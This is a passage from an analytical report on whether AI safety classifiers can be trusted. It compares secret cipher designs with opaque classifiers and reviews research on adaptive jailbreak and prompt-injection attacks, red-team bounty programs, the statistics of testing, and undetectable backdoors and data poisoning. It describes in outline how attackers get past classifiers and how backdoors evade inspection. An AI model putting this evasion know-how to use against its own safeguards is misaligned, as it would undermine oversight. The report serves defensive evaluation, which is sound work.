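| Crypto1 (MIFARE Classic) | 1994 | 2008 | 48 bits | Far below 48 bits | Transit operators |
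| GEA-1 | About 2000 | 2021 | 64 bits | 40 bits | Mobile internet users |
| TEA1 | Late 1990s | 2023 | 80 bits | 32 bits | Infrastructure operators and some police and military agencies |
| Skipjack | 1993 | 1998 | 80 bits | About 80 bits | Nobody, as far as the cipher is concerned |
| DES | 1977 | 1975; reasons for the tables in 1994 | 56 bits | Close to 56 bits in practice | Organizations that kept using it too long |
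| Dual_EC_DRBG | 2006 | 2006; constants never convincingly explained | Up to 256 bits | Almost none against anyone with the matching secret | Users of affected products, such as Juniper's firewalls |
| AES | 2001 | 1998 | 128, 192 or 256 bits | About 126 bits for the 128-bit version | Nobody so far |
| SIDH | Experiments only | 2011 | 128 bits for the version broken first | Broken in about an hour | Almost nobody |

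Secrecy delayed public research. The full designs of A5/1, Crypto1, GEA-1 and TEA1 became public between 8 and about 26 years after the ciphers came into use. Once researchers had a full design, they published a serious attack within about a year. These delays are upper limits on how long secrecy protected users, because someone could have found a weakness earlier and used it without telling anyone. The 2006 cable came 17 years before TEA1's customers learned how weak the cipher was.

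The delay also made repairs more expensive, because people kept buying the equipment. Meijer and colleagues point out that a TETRA network can change ciphers only by replacing or updating every radio, with no secure transition period. Cryptographers found Magenta's flaws before anyone had to replace equipment.

However, export rules or government pressure explain much of the weakness that secrecy hid in A5/1, GEA-1 and TEA1. In the 1990s American companies also had to limit the browsers they sold abroad to 40-bit keys, but they said so openly, so buyers could take the risk into account. The clearest harm from secrecy in the European cases is that customers could not take the risk into account. All three ciphers also came from European telecommunications standards, so they are weaker evidence about secret designs in general than three unrelated cases would be.

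A larger problem is selection bias in the public record. Researchers can buy a phone, a transit card or a police radio and take it apart, but they can seldom get hold of a military cipher machine. They are also more likely to publish when they find something wrong. Suppose 20 out of 100 secret ciphers are weak. If researchers publish analyses of 12 weak ciphers and 4 strong ones, 75% of the ciphers in the public record will be weak, compared with 20% of all 100.

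The table omits secret designs that were never exposed. Some may have been excellent, and secrecy may have protected them further, while others may have failed without their users finding out. Nobody can therefore use the cases in the table to estimate how often secret ciphers are weak, or even know whether those cases make secrecy look worse or better than it is.

The cases can still disprove general rules. TEA1 was in service for about a quarter of a century before an attack on it became public, so a clean record does not show that a secret design is sound. Skipjack is a counterexample to the claim that secret designs are always weak. To estimate a failure rate, researchers would need a list of designs drawn up before anyone knew which ones would fail. The 15 entries in the AES competition form such a list, but no comparable list of secret ciphers is public.

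## Whether an attacker is held back by not knowing the design

Secrecy delayed the researchers who eventually broke weak ciphers, though it did not make the ciphers stronger. An opaque classifier might delay attackers too, since if its own designers don't know what triggers it, attackers can hardly know in advance. How much this helps depends on how much an attacker needs to know. Researchers have measured that mostly on image classifiers, which can mislabel a picture after a change too small for a person to notice.

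### What a wrong guess costs

The best evidence that concealment helps comes from *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026), which studies attackers who can neither see the target classifier nor send it trial pictures. Such an attacker alters a picture until it fools a substitute, usually a model trained on the same public data, and hopes that it will fool the target too. The attacker has to guess whether the target is "defended", meaning that its developers built it to resist altered pictures, and choose a similar substitute.

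The team tried nine published attacks on 181 models, 92 undefended and 89 defended. The models classified pictures from CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten categories, or from ImageNet. The table gives the average rise in the target's error rate, in percentage points.

| Target | Attacker's substitute | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | Undefended (right guess) | 71.4 | 33.3 |
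| Undefended | Defended (wrong guess) | 19.3 | 7.1 |
| Defended | Defended (right guess) | 8.1 | 4.0 |
| Defended | Undefended (wrong guess) | 2.5 | 1.7 |

Attacks based on a right guess did two to five times as much damage as those based on a wrong one. The attacker did not have to guess which defense the target used, because defended substitutes worked even when their defenses differed from the target's. Two of the weakest attacks did not follow this pattern on defended ImageNet models.

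Attackers don't have to guess blindly, though. They can work out what a sensible defender would do. Fenaux and colleagues therefore treated the choice as a game, in which the attacker wants the target's error rate to be high and the defender wants it to be low. These are the error rates for one of the strongest attacks on ImageNet:

| | Target undefended | Target defended |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacker uses an undefended substitute** | 58.16% | 30.01% |
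| **Attacker uses a defended substitute** | 34.84% | 36.41% |

Suppose both sides choose at the same time. If the defender always defended the model, the attacker would always use a defended substitute, and the error rate would be 36.41%. The defender can do slightly better by leaving the model undefended with some probability *p*, so that the attacker is never sure. The best *p* makes the attacker's two options equally good:

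58.16p + 30.01(1 − p) = 34.84p + 36.41(1 − p)

This gives a *p* of about 0.215 and an error rate of 36.07%, whichever substitute the attacker uses. If the attacker sees the defender's choice before moving, the defender can no longer exploit the attacker's uncertainty and should always defend. The error rate then returns to 36.41%, so knowing the defender's choice lets this attacker raise it by 0.34 percentage points.

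On CIFAR-10, knowing the defender's choice did not help this attack. Defending the model was better for the defender whatever the attacker did, so the attacker could already predict that choice. Across the nine attacks, knowing the choice helped in five cases on CIFAR-10, by an average of 0.46 points, and in six on ImageNet, by an average of 0.33. When the attacker could also pick the best of the nine attacks, knowing the choice gave no advantage on CIFAR-10 and an advantage of 0.18 points on ImageNet.

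Concealment thus protects far better against a careless attacker than against a thoughtful one. In the ImageNet game, an attacker who uses an undefended substitute against a defended target loses 6.4 points. Researchers made the same mistake in earlier benchmarks, which used only undefended substitutes and so understated the damage that the best attack could do to defended models by a factor of 3.7 on CIFAR-10 and 2.2 on ImageNet.

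Fenaux and colleagues conclude that hiding whether a model is defended benefits the defender. Their results support this, but the benefit is small, and the defender gets it only by leaving the model unprotected about a fifth of the time. No company would do that with a classifier that guards against weapons. Fenaux and colleagues suggest that switching between several defenses might work better, but they did not test this. Their game also covers hiding only one fact about the target, which is whether it is defended. Hiding the weights or the outputs protects a model more, since attackers who have the weights do better than those who can only send queries, who do better than those who rely on substitute models.

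### Defenses that only slowed the search

Attackers with access to a classifier usually have a computer search for an input that it misjudges, rather than trying to understand how it works. With white-box access, the search can follow gradients, which measure how the classifier's score would change if each part of the input changed slightly.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine image defenses that a leading machine learning conference had accepted that year. The designers of all nine claimed that their defenses would withstand an attacker with white-box access. Seven of the defenses worked by making the gradients missing, misleading, random or too unstable to use. This stopped the usual search for inputs that fool the classifier, but such inputs still existed. Athalye and colleagues searched in other ways and defeated six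 of the seven defenses completely and the seventh partly. Tested on their own, the six had an accuracy of 9% or less under these attacks.

The designers knew exactly how their defenses were built, but they still mistook a failed search for a lack of weaknesses. Athalye and colleagues list some warning signs, such as attackers who can't see the weights doing better than those who can. Seeing the weights should only help an attacker, so in that case the defense is probably just obstructing the search.

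Someone attacking a classifier through a chatbot usually can't see its weights, gradients or scores. But the UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (February 2026) reports that testers defeated strong classifiers deployed by Anthropic and OpenAI, even though they could see only whether each input was blocked. A company cannot easily hide whether an input was blocked, because people with harmless questions need to know why they got no answer.

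Hiding a whole extra classifier may work better. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, gave Llama Guard 49 inputs that had been designed to fool a different text classifier, and it flagged 37 of them. In another test, an attacker who could see inside two closely related classifiers and targeted both got past both on 11 of 20 prompts. These tests were small and used different pairs of classifiers, so comparing them doesn't show exactly how much secrecy helps. The informed attacker still failed on nine prompts, which suggests that a second classifier gives some protection even after attackers learn about it.

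### A lock without a key

Cryptographers expect attackers to search too. Following Kerckhoffs's principle, they keep only the key secret and make the possible keys too numerous to try.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) applies the same standard to learned defenses. The paper calls it unreasonable to assume that a defense's design will stay secret, even if attackers can only send queries. Developers may keep a small piece of information secret, but it should generally be efficient to replace if it leaks and impossible to extract by querying the system.

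It is hard to find a part of a safety classifier that would serve as such a key. A new cipher key works as well as the old one. The weights fail this first condition because retraining takes time and the new classifier may raise more false alarms, as Fable 5's did. The threshold is a single number and quick to change, but attackers can estimate it from what gets through. Developers could also add fresh randomness to each decision, which Carlini and colleagues accept as a legitimate secret. However, some of the defenses that Athalye and colleagues beat relied on randomness, so a secret can meet both conditions and still not protect the classifier.

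Retraining a network may not remove its weaknesses, whereas changing a cipher key makes a stolen key useless for reading later messages. In *Sitatapatra*, Shumailov, Gao and colleagues (2019) trained the same type of image network twice from different random starting points. A strong attack designed for one copy cut that copy's accuracy from 91% to 0.6%. The same altered pictures cut the other copy's accuracy from 94% to 13%, although the attacker had never used that copy. Some other attacks carried over much less.

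Sitatapatra is an attempt to give neural networks a key. (Ross Anderson, who helped design it, argued that openness helps attackers and defenders equally.) The key is a formula that marks certain internal values as forbidden. Training discourages the network from producing those values on ordinary pictures, so if one appears later, it sets off an alarm. Networks with different keys have different forbidden values, and a picture designed to fool one network may set off the alarm in another.

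When the two copies had different keys, the second copy flagged 96% of the pictures from the strong attack. But when an attack made subtler changes, the second copy mislabeled about 39% of the pictures and flagged fewer than 1%. Attacks also carried over more easily between networks whose keys were too similar.

Each new key requires another round of training. Shumailov and colleagues think a company that sells cheap cameras could manage perhaps several dozen keys, but not one for each camera. Even a weak 40-bit cipher has about a trillion possible keys. They concede that an attacker with access to one camera can still find pictures that fool it, so the key only stops the attack from spreading to cameras with other keys. That would be useful to a bank whose cameras resemble a cheap model sold for homes. A key would do less for a chatbot, because an attacker can practice on the same classifier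 that guards everyone's conversations.

Other keyed defenses depend on assumptions that would be hard to meet in a chatbot. *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (2018) proposes transforming each picture with a secret key before classifying it. The paper acknowledges that an attacker who could see the transformed pictures would easily discover the key. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) describes a similar method that assumes attackers never see the model's output under the correct key. But every user of a public chatbot sees what the guarded system does with a request.

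Even a good key would protect a classifier less than it protects a message. Reading an encrypted message requires the key or an equivalent shortcut, but an attacker can get past a classifier with just one harmful input that it misclassifies. The attacker can find such an input without learning any of the classifier's secrets.

### What the designer knows

The 2018 proposal says its secret key gives the defender an "information advantage" over the attacker. A secret cipher gives its designers the same kind of advantage. The designers of TEA1, for example, knew how weak it was.

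Opacity gives the designer no such advantage. Staff who don't know where a classifier's gaps are cannot close them, warn users about them or watch for people exploiting them. Whoever finds a gap first knows more about it than the designer does, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5.

Designers do have other advantages. They can see every score and activation, test the classifier as often as they like, and study everyone's blocked attempts. These advantages come from controlling the system, so designers would still have them if they understood it. They let a company search for gaps faster than outsiders can, but the company has the harder task. Athalye and colleagues point out that a defender has to show that no attack can succeed, while an attacker has to find only one that does.

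Somebody who steals the classifier can attack it without knowing what its weights track. Unlike the design of TEA1, the weights are almost meaningless to a human reader, but the thief can use them to calculate gradients and can run the classifier as many times as necessary with nobody watching. Opacity probably hurts the defender more than the attacker, because designers who don't know what the weights track cannot rule out failures that nobody has thought to test for.

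### What Anthropic publishes and withholds

Companies still have to decide how much to tell the public. Anthropic's documents from 2026 are fairly open about what its safeguards are for and how they fit together. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, discloses that some users are exempt from the company's classifiers for chemical and biological weapons, including up to 10,000 at one life sciences company. It also says that the company had given less priority to looking for jailbreaks in past conversations because this had not proved useful enough. (Claude began grading its own conversations later, in June.) The company also publishes Claude's system prompts, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation starts.

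The *Risk Report* also leaves out a section on safeguards and details of how Anthropic vets exempt users and looks for jailbreaks on sale online, citing "public safety considerations". Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, which sets out its plans for future safeguards, omits some information too. Anthropic says this is to protect its intellectual property and to avoid telling potential attackers too much about its current protections.

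Some of this could be a legitimate secret by the standard of Carlini and colleagues, because a company can change the questions it asks exempt users, or the websites it watches, much faster than it can retrain a classifier. But Anthropic gives the full roadmap to all its full-time employees, so it may well leak. The safeguards should therefore be strong enough to work even after a leak, but the public cannot check whether they are from the redacted version. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for outside review of the company's risk reports, and the reviewers could check on the public's behalf if they saw the missing parts.

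Outsiders can also test the classifiers under contract. Anthropic pays up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak that gets answers to its biology questions, and an average of more than 100 people a month have taken part since May 2025. Participants have to sign a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic can train its safeguards on their attempts. As with the review of Skipjack, the public has to rely on what insiders choose to report, but this testing has gone on for much longer.

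Secrecy also affects how Anthropic proposes to rate jailbreaks. Its draft scale for cybersecurity adds up four scores: how much a jailbreak helps an attacker, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily an attacker could find it. A public technique gets the highest score for ease of discovery. One that takes months of specialist work to find, or that a trusted person has reported in confidence, gets zero. This is a sensible way to decide what to fix first, since a published technique is more urgent. However, the company may not know whether someone else has already found the same technique and kept it secret.

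## Whether passing tests predicts resistance to attackers who adapt

A developer who cannot interpret a classifier's weights, and cannot assume attackers know little about it, has to rely mainly on test results. The value of those results depends largely on who chose the test inputs.

### What a perfect score proves

Suppose a developer draws 1,000 harmful requests at random from a large collection, and the classifier blocks them all. It may still fail on part of the collection, because the test could have missed those requests by luck. If it fails on a share *p* of the collection, the chance of drawing 1,000 requests without a single failure is (1 − p)^1,000. Statisticians usually look for the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5%:

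(1 − p)^1,000 = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.003

The developer can then say with 95% confidence that the classifier fails on no more than about 0.3% of the collection. When *n* trials produce no failures, the limit is roughly 3/*n*, so 10,000 clean trials would lower it to 0.03%.

This limit applies only to requests drawn from the same collection in the same proportions, and an attacker has no reason to keep to those proportions. Suppose the classifier catches everything except one odd phrasing, which appears in one in a million requests. A test of 1,000 random requests has a 99.9% chance of not including that phrasing, in which case the developer sees a perfect score. The 0.3% limit is correct, since the true failure rate on the collection is 0.0001%, but an attacker who finds the phrasing can use it in every request and get through each time.

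The developer would need to run about three million random tests for a 95% chance of drawing that phrasing at least once. People can also word a request in ways that the collection doesn't contain, and drawing more tests from it would never reveal failures on those wordings.

It is hard to test a classifier on inputs like those it will receive in use, even without an attacker. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) studied four detectors that read a model's internal states. They set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of the harmless prompts in a curated collection. One detector then flagged between 12% and 27% of harmless prompts from real chatbot users, depending on which model it guarded. Setting the threshold on real prompts instead controlled false alarms better, but it also showed that some detectors with high overall scores caught few attacks of certain types.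 All the attacks used methods that other researchers had already published, so these gaps appeared before anyone had adapted to the detectors.

In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) report this limit in their own detector, which learns only from safe text and flags whatever looks unusual. With Meta's Llama 3 as the guarded model, it scored a random unsafe example above a random safe one about 94% of the time. They then ran a known adaptive attack with 50 harmful requests. The attack was designed to stop the model from refusing, not to evade the detector. It worked on 49 of the requests, and the detector flagged none of the 50. By the formula above, the detector probably catches less than 6% of attacks of this kind.

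Chen and colleagues therefore claim only that their detector finds new kinds of unsafe input from people who are not adapting to a defense. They explain that the 94% describes a fixed set of examples, whereas an attacker keeps changing an input until it scores below the threshold. This can be easy even when the detector ranks examples well.

Attackers who adapt don't always defeat a detector completely. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) describes a linear probe that caught every ordinary prompt injection in a test at a false-alarm rate of 5%. After an attacker with white-box access tuned the attack to evade the probe, the probe caught 47.5%. The tuned attack had almost no effect on a separate text classifier, which caught 62.5% before the tuning and 60% after. This gives some support for combining a probe with a text classifier, as Anthropic does, although an attacker who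 knew about both could target both.

### Twelve published defenses

In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner got past ten published methods for detecting altered images. In 2020 Florian Tramèr, Carlini and two colleagues defeated thirteen newer image defenses, even though their designers had tried to test them against adaptive attackers.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere did the same for language models in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025; USENIX Security 2026). They tested twelve defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The designers of most of these defenses had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. Attacks tailored to each defense succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

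| Type of defense | How it is meant to work | Success of the adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Extra instructions keep the model on the user's task or tell it to refuse | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, about 95% or more; RPO, 98% |
| Training | Developers train the model on known attacks | Circuit Breakers and StruQ, 100%; MetaSecAlign, 96% |
| Filtering | A separate classifier screens the text | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor, 90% or more; PIGuard, 71% |
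| Secret knowledge | A hidden check relies on something the attacker shouldn't know | Data Sentinel, every case; MELON, 95% |

The four filters most resemble the mechanisms in this report because each is a trained classifier. Model Armor is a commercial Google product, so the failures were not limited to academic prototypes.

Nasr and colleagues considered attackers with three levels of access, from those who see only a model's final output to those with its weights. Against the filters, they used an automated search with access to each filter's verdict and confidence score. They set no tight limit on computing power because they wanted to know whether a defense could be broken, not how much computing that would take. In practice, the attacks on the filters took little. The search could make up to 800 attempts in each scenario but usually stopped improving after 100 to 200. With Google's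 Gemini 2.5 Pro as the guarded model, the median successful search needed fewer than 50 attempts against each of the four filters.

The results for another model, GPT-5 Mini, show that a static test can be badly misleading. The team ran a fixed set of attacks on it, first with no added defense and then with each of seven defenses, and no attack succeeded in any of the eight tests. The adaptive search succeeded in 75% of scenarios with no added defense and in 47% to 81% with one, depending on the defense.

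As a group, people did better than the search. More than 500 took part in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes, and together they beat every challenge. On 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, at least one person succeeded in each one, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favors the humans, because many people tried each scenario and the search had only one run. Only three participants attempted all 29. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

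Nasr and colleagues warn readers not to use their figures to rank the defenses. They tested each one largely as its designers had, so the tasks, models and attack methods differ. PIGuard's 71% may mean that it is harder to beat than the other filters, but it may also partly reflect how much PIGuard blocks in general. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 74% to 39%.

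The search succeeded against MELON in 76% of scenarios without any information about the defense and in 95% with the published description. Keeping the design secret therefore helped, but not enough to make MELON a reliable defense.

The team left out CaMeL and similar systems, which fix an agent's plan before it reads any outside content. Attacks on such systems are certain to fail in most of the chosen scenarios, so there was little to measure. The omission is consistent with the case for guarantees, although guarantees make agents less useful.

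Developers have continued to publish defenses that fail when somebody else tests them. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) examines one whose developers had reported no successful attacks in certain settings. The researchers studied how the defense reached its decisions, found a structural weakness, and got past the defense up to 53.4% of the time. They then designed a replacement and gave an attacker full knowledge of it. The strongest attack succeeded 7% of the time and took 13 times as much computation. This is a much better test than most new defenses get, but the people who ran it had also designed the replacement.

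### Thousands of hours against one defense

The best evidence for testing comes from Constitutional Classifiers, the Anthropic system described at the start of this report. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested a prototype for two months. They chose 405 participants from 800 applicants, and 183 of those chosen made a serious attempt to break it. Participants knew how the system was structured and could earn up to $15,000 by finding a single strategy that got answers to ten forbidden questions. The team estimates that participants spent about 4,700 hours in total, plausibly between roughly 3,200 and 7,400.

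Nobody succeeded on all ten questions. An answer counted as a success if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. Nine of the 113 reports succeeded on more than six questions. When the team required full detail, no report succeeded on more than five. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which would have made it useless as a product.

Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version of the classifiers, which raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. In their tests, 86% of computer-generated attacks succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% succeeded with them. The set included attack methods that the classifiers had not seen in training, but the test was static, so the attacks did not adapt to the classifiers.

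Whether a safety mechanism passes a test can depend on when the test ends. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to get a guarded version of Claude to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants who passed at least one question spent about 3,700 hours on the trial. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days. Four participants did on the sixth and seventh days, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

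The trial was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try out the instructions to learn whether they worked. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could update them and investigate people who kept triggering them. On the third day it announced prizes of $10,000 and $20,000, which may have contributed to the late successes.

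Cunningham and colleagues later tested four versions of the system in similar bounty programs. They counted an attack as a serious weakness if it got answers to more than five of eight questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| Version | Attempts | Serious weaknesses | Per thousand attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
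| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier (final version) | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The rate fell by nearly three-quarters from the first version to the last, and the final version also refused less traffic than the first. But these rates are based on very few serious weaknesses. If the final version were no better than the first, testers would have found about 3.7 on average in 198,000 attempts, with a 12% chance of finding one or none. The last three versions cannot be told apart on this evidence, but together they had 8 weaknesses in 993,000 attempts. If they were no better than the first version, a gap this large between their combined rate and the first version's would arise less than 5% of the time, so the later versions were probably better.

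These calculations treat each attempt as an independent draw, which is generous because most attempts are small variations on earlier ones by the same person. The programs also differed in other ways. For example, the versions guarded different models, and Cunningham and colleagues replaced four of the eight questions partway through.

According to a footnote, no participant in the bounty program found a universal jailbreak for the third version, but experts outside the program did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Participants had made hundreds of thousands of attempts without finding a weakness that other attackers could find.

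### Repairs by diagnosis and by retraining

Developers also run these tests to learn what to fix. The largest drop in the table followed the diagnosis described earlier, that neither classifier saw the whole exchange. Cunningham and colleagues replaced both with a single classifier of the kind that had been reading prompts, and showed it the answers as well. It needed no special training. The rate of serious weaknesses fell by about half, although some of the gain may have come from using a larger model to read the answers.

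In the 2025 program, one participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues traced it to a programming mistake that let up to 128 more tokens reach the user after the classifier had correctly flagged an answer. Cunningham and colleagues found more bugs of this type and concluded that developers need to test the system end to end.

Retraining has a more mixed record. For the third version, the team trained new classifiers from newer models and arranged them in two stages. The resulting system cost less than a fifth as much to run as the second version, but the rate of serious weaknesses hardly changed. The newly trained classifier for Fable 5 closed the reported gap in its safeguards but raised more false alarms.

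Neither of the diagnosed repairs required interpreting the classifier's weights. Each concerned either the classifier's input or how the software used its output, and people can investigate both without understanding how the classifier works.

### Why the two sets of results differ

Adaptive attackers beat nearly all of the twelve published defenses, while Constitutional Classifiers held up fairly well. The tests were very different.

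| Test | Who attacked | Effort | Reward | When it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated search on published defenses | The researchers, using software | Up to 800 attempts per scenario | None beyond the research result | At the first success or after 800 attempts |
| Competition on published defenses | More than 500 people | 40 challenges | $20,000 in prizes | With every challenge beaten |
| 2025 bounty program | 183 active participants | About 4,700 hours | Up to $15,000 per report; $95,000 paid in all | After two months |
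| 2025 public trial | 339 people who passed at least one question | About 3,700 hours | $55,000 paid to four winners | After seven days |
| 2026 bounty program, final version | Participants recruited by Anthropic | About 1,700 hours | Up to $35,000 | After about 198,000 attempts |

Part of the difference comes from what counted as a success. An attack on one of the twelve defenses usually had to work on one task, while an attack on Constitutional Classifiers had to produce detailed answers to most or all of a list of questions. In the 2025 bounty program, more than 30 reports got at least a half-detailed answer to the easiest question, and four did so for the hardest. If one answer had been enough, the prototype would have failed too. Effort doesn't explain the difference, since the people attacking Constitutional Classifiers made far more attempts.

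The stricter standard for counting an attack as successful is reasonable for weapons, because a person with little training would need correct answers about many steps. It would be too lenient on the defenses of an agent with access to somebody's email, where one successful attack can do the damage.

The amount of work that went into the defense also seems to matter. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) describes how his team at the UK AI Security Institute attacks models at the request of several leading companies. On one model, the team needed about five hours to get past the safeguards against biological misuse, but only about ten minutes for other harmful requests. The attackers and the model were the same, so the most likely reason is that the company had put more work into its biological safeguards.

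The incentives differed too. Researchers who retest a published defense gain most by breaking it. Anthropic paid people to find weaknesses, but it had an interest in the defense holding up, and it chose the participants, questions and rewards. In the 2025 program, participants could earn the full reward for answers with half the usual detail, so they had little reason to look for a stronger attack. The 2026 program paid extra for answers with at least 75% of the detail.

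### What makes red-teaming informative

Besides planting a weakness for testers to find, a company can check their skill by seeing whether they break an older version. Anthropic's participants found 13 serious weaknesses in the first of the four versions, including four universal jailbreaks that took an average of 27 hours each. Incompetence alone is therefore unlikely to explain why a similar program found only one weakness in the final version. Few of the twelve published defenses had comparable evidence. A fixed set of old attacks that never succeeds against GPT-5 Mini, even with no added defense, cannot show that a defense is working.

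Nasr and colleagues recommend telling testers about every defense in the system. Cunningham and colleagues found that giving participants sample questions and the grading criteria improved their reports. Both practices make the test harder to withstand than most real attacks, so passing it is stronger evidence that a system will resist real attackers.

Somebody also has to check the attacks that are graded as successes. Sharma and colleagues found that many of the best reports had exploited the grading, for instance with very long answers that scored points but were of little use to an attacker. The automated attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second* sometimes exploited the grading in a similar way, so the team checked them by hand. Grading errors can also make a defense look stronger than it is. In the public trial, the automatic grader refused to grade about 1% of answers, and 10% for one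 of the questions.

Finally, developers should decide in advance when the test will end, and should report what happened outside it. Otherwise, a company could stop after a week in which attackers happened to fail and report a perfect score. Cunningham and colleagues deserve credit for disclosing the outside experts' success, which made the results of their bounty program look worse.

### How much testing is enough, and for how long

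The formula for random trials has a counterpart for hours of attack. If testers work for *T* hours without success, and their chance of success is the same in every hour, then with 95% confidence they would succeed no more than about 3/*T* times per hour. The chance that a similar attacker succeeds within *B* hours is then at most:

1 − e^(−3B/T)

Testers spent 1,736 hours on the final version of Constitutional Classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak. From this result, the formula gives an upper limit on an attacker's chance of success of about 10% with 60 hours of work and 63% with 580 hours. Lowering the 60-hour limit to 1% would require about 18,000 hours of testing without a success.

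The formula only approximates the risk from real attackers. The last two days of the public trial suggest that attackers' chances of success rise as they learn, and the outside experts were evidently better than the average participant. Both make the true risk from a skilled attacker higher than the formula implies. But a real attacker gets no help from a grader and may lose an account after too many blocked requests, which lowers the risk. The formula is most useful for guarding against overconfidence, because it shows how little even a long, successful test can rule out.

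By this measure, the 2026 results justify relying on the final version to stop most people who have ordinary skills and would give up after a few dozen hours, but not relying on it alone against a skilled and patient team. To justify that, a company would need experts at least as good as the ones who beat the third version to attack the finished system, with full knowledge of its design, for many times as long as the feared attacker could keep trying. These experts would also need to have broken earlier versions in the same way. Even then, the company would be relying on a judgment that no better attackers exist.

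The false-alarm rate is easier to trust because harmless users are not trying to trigger the classifier. But it may also change if people start using the model for different things.

Good test results also go out of date. Developers have to test again after retraining the classifier or changing the guarded model, because the probe reads that model's activations and a changed model needs a new probe. Attackers also keep improving. Davies reported that the time his team needed to break a model had risen from ten minutes to more than seven hours between two releases six months apart. But the team had still broken every model it tried, and had developed more sophisticated attacks each time defenses improved. In February 2026, a month after Cunningham and colleagues published their results, Davies's institute reported defeating classifiers that Anthropic had deployed.

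A one-time test justifies relying on a safety mechanism for a few months at most, and for less if someone changes the system or discovers a new kind of attack. Continuous testing can extend that period. Anthropic's current bounty program, for example, provides new evidence as long as skilled people keep trying to break the safeguards and the company reports what they find.

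## What looking inside a learned mechanism can establish

Companies have white-box access to their own safety mechanisms, which means they can read the weights and watch the activations as a mechanism runs. They could give outside reviewers the same access. How much those reviewers would learn depends partly on whether the people who trained the mechanism were honest, so the access might not reduce the need for testing as much as it seems to.

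### A backdoor that inspection cannot find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The classifier approves or rejects each loan based on the customer's name, age, income and address and the amount requested. It does well when the bank tests it on applications the company never saw. But the company has planted a backdoor, and it sells customers a "profile-cleaning" service that tells them which small details to change, such as the last digits of the amount, so that the classifier approves the loan.

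The bank's check misses the backdoor because applications altered in this way almost never appear in ordinary data. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a much more thorough examination can miss it too. They call a backdoor black-box undetectable if no efficient program can tell the backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one by sending it inputs and seeing the outputs. They call it white-box undetectable if no efficient program can do so even with the weights, the rest of the network's description and the training data. A program is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the classifier's size.

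| | Black-box result | White-box result |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any classifier | Two kinds of small network, each with one hidden layer that starts from random weights |
| Assumption | One-way functions exist | Certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard, or, for the other kind of network, finding a faint pattern hidden in random data is hard |
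| What the trainer tampers with | The classifier itself | Only the random numbers used in training |

The white-box result is more surprising. The company can use exactly the training method and data that the bank specified, then hand over everything, including the random numbers used in training. The bank still cannot tell whether the company chose those numbers dishonestly, unless it can solve lattice problems that cryptographers believe are infeasible. Some encryption meant to withstand quantum computers depends on the same problems.

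However, the networks in the white-box proof are far simpler than a language model. Developers also normally train all of a network's weights after setting them randomly, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the backdoor would survive that training. They describe the result as a proof of concept.

The black-box result applies to safety classifiers of any size, but it doesn't guarantee that the backdoor stays hidden from someone who reads the network. Even so, without the trainer's secret key, no efficient program can use the full weights to find an input on which the backdoored classifier and the original disagree. An auditor might therefore discover that a backdoor exists and still be unable to trigger it. A little retraining may not remove the backdoor either, because a dishonest trainer can build any network so that the usual kind of further training leaves the network unchanged.

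These proofs also limit what anyone can certify. Suppose researchers invented a training method that produced robust classifiers, which no small change to an input could fool. For the kinds of training that the white-box result covers, a dishonest trainer could supply a classifier that no efficient test could distinguish from a robust one, although a small change to any input would fool it. A buyer can try to remove backdoors without detecting them, or supply the random numbers for training and demand proof that the trainer used them. That proof would take the trainer considerably more work than the training. It also helps little when the buyer is paying for expertise as well as computing power, because the buyer then has no training recipe to check against.

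### Backdoors that arrive in the training data

Many attackers cannot train the model and can only slip examples into its training data, which researchers call poisoning. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proves that backdoors planted this way cannot be hidden nearly as well as those planted by someone who trains the model.

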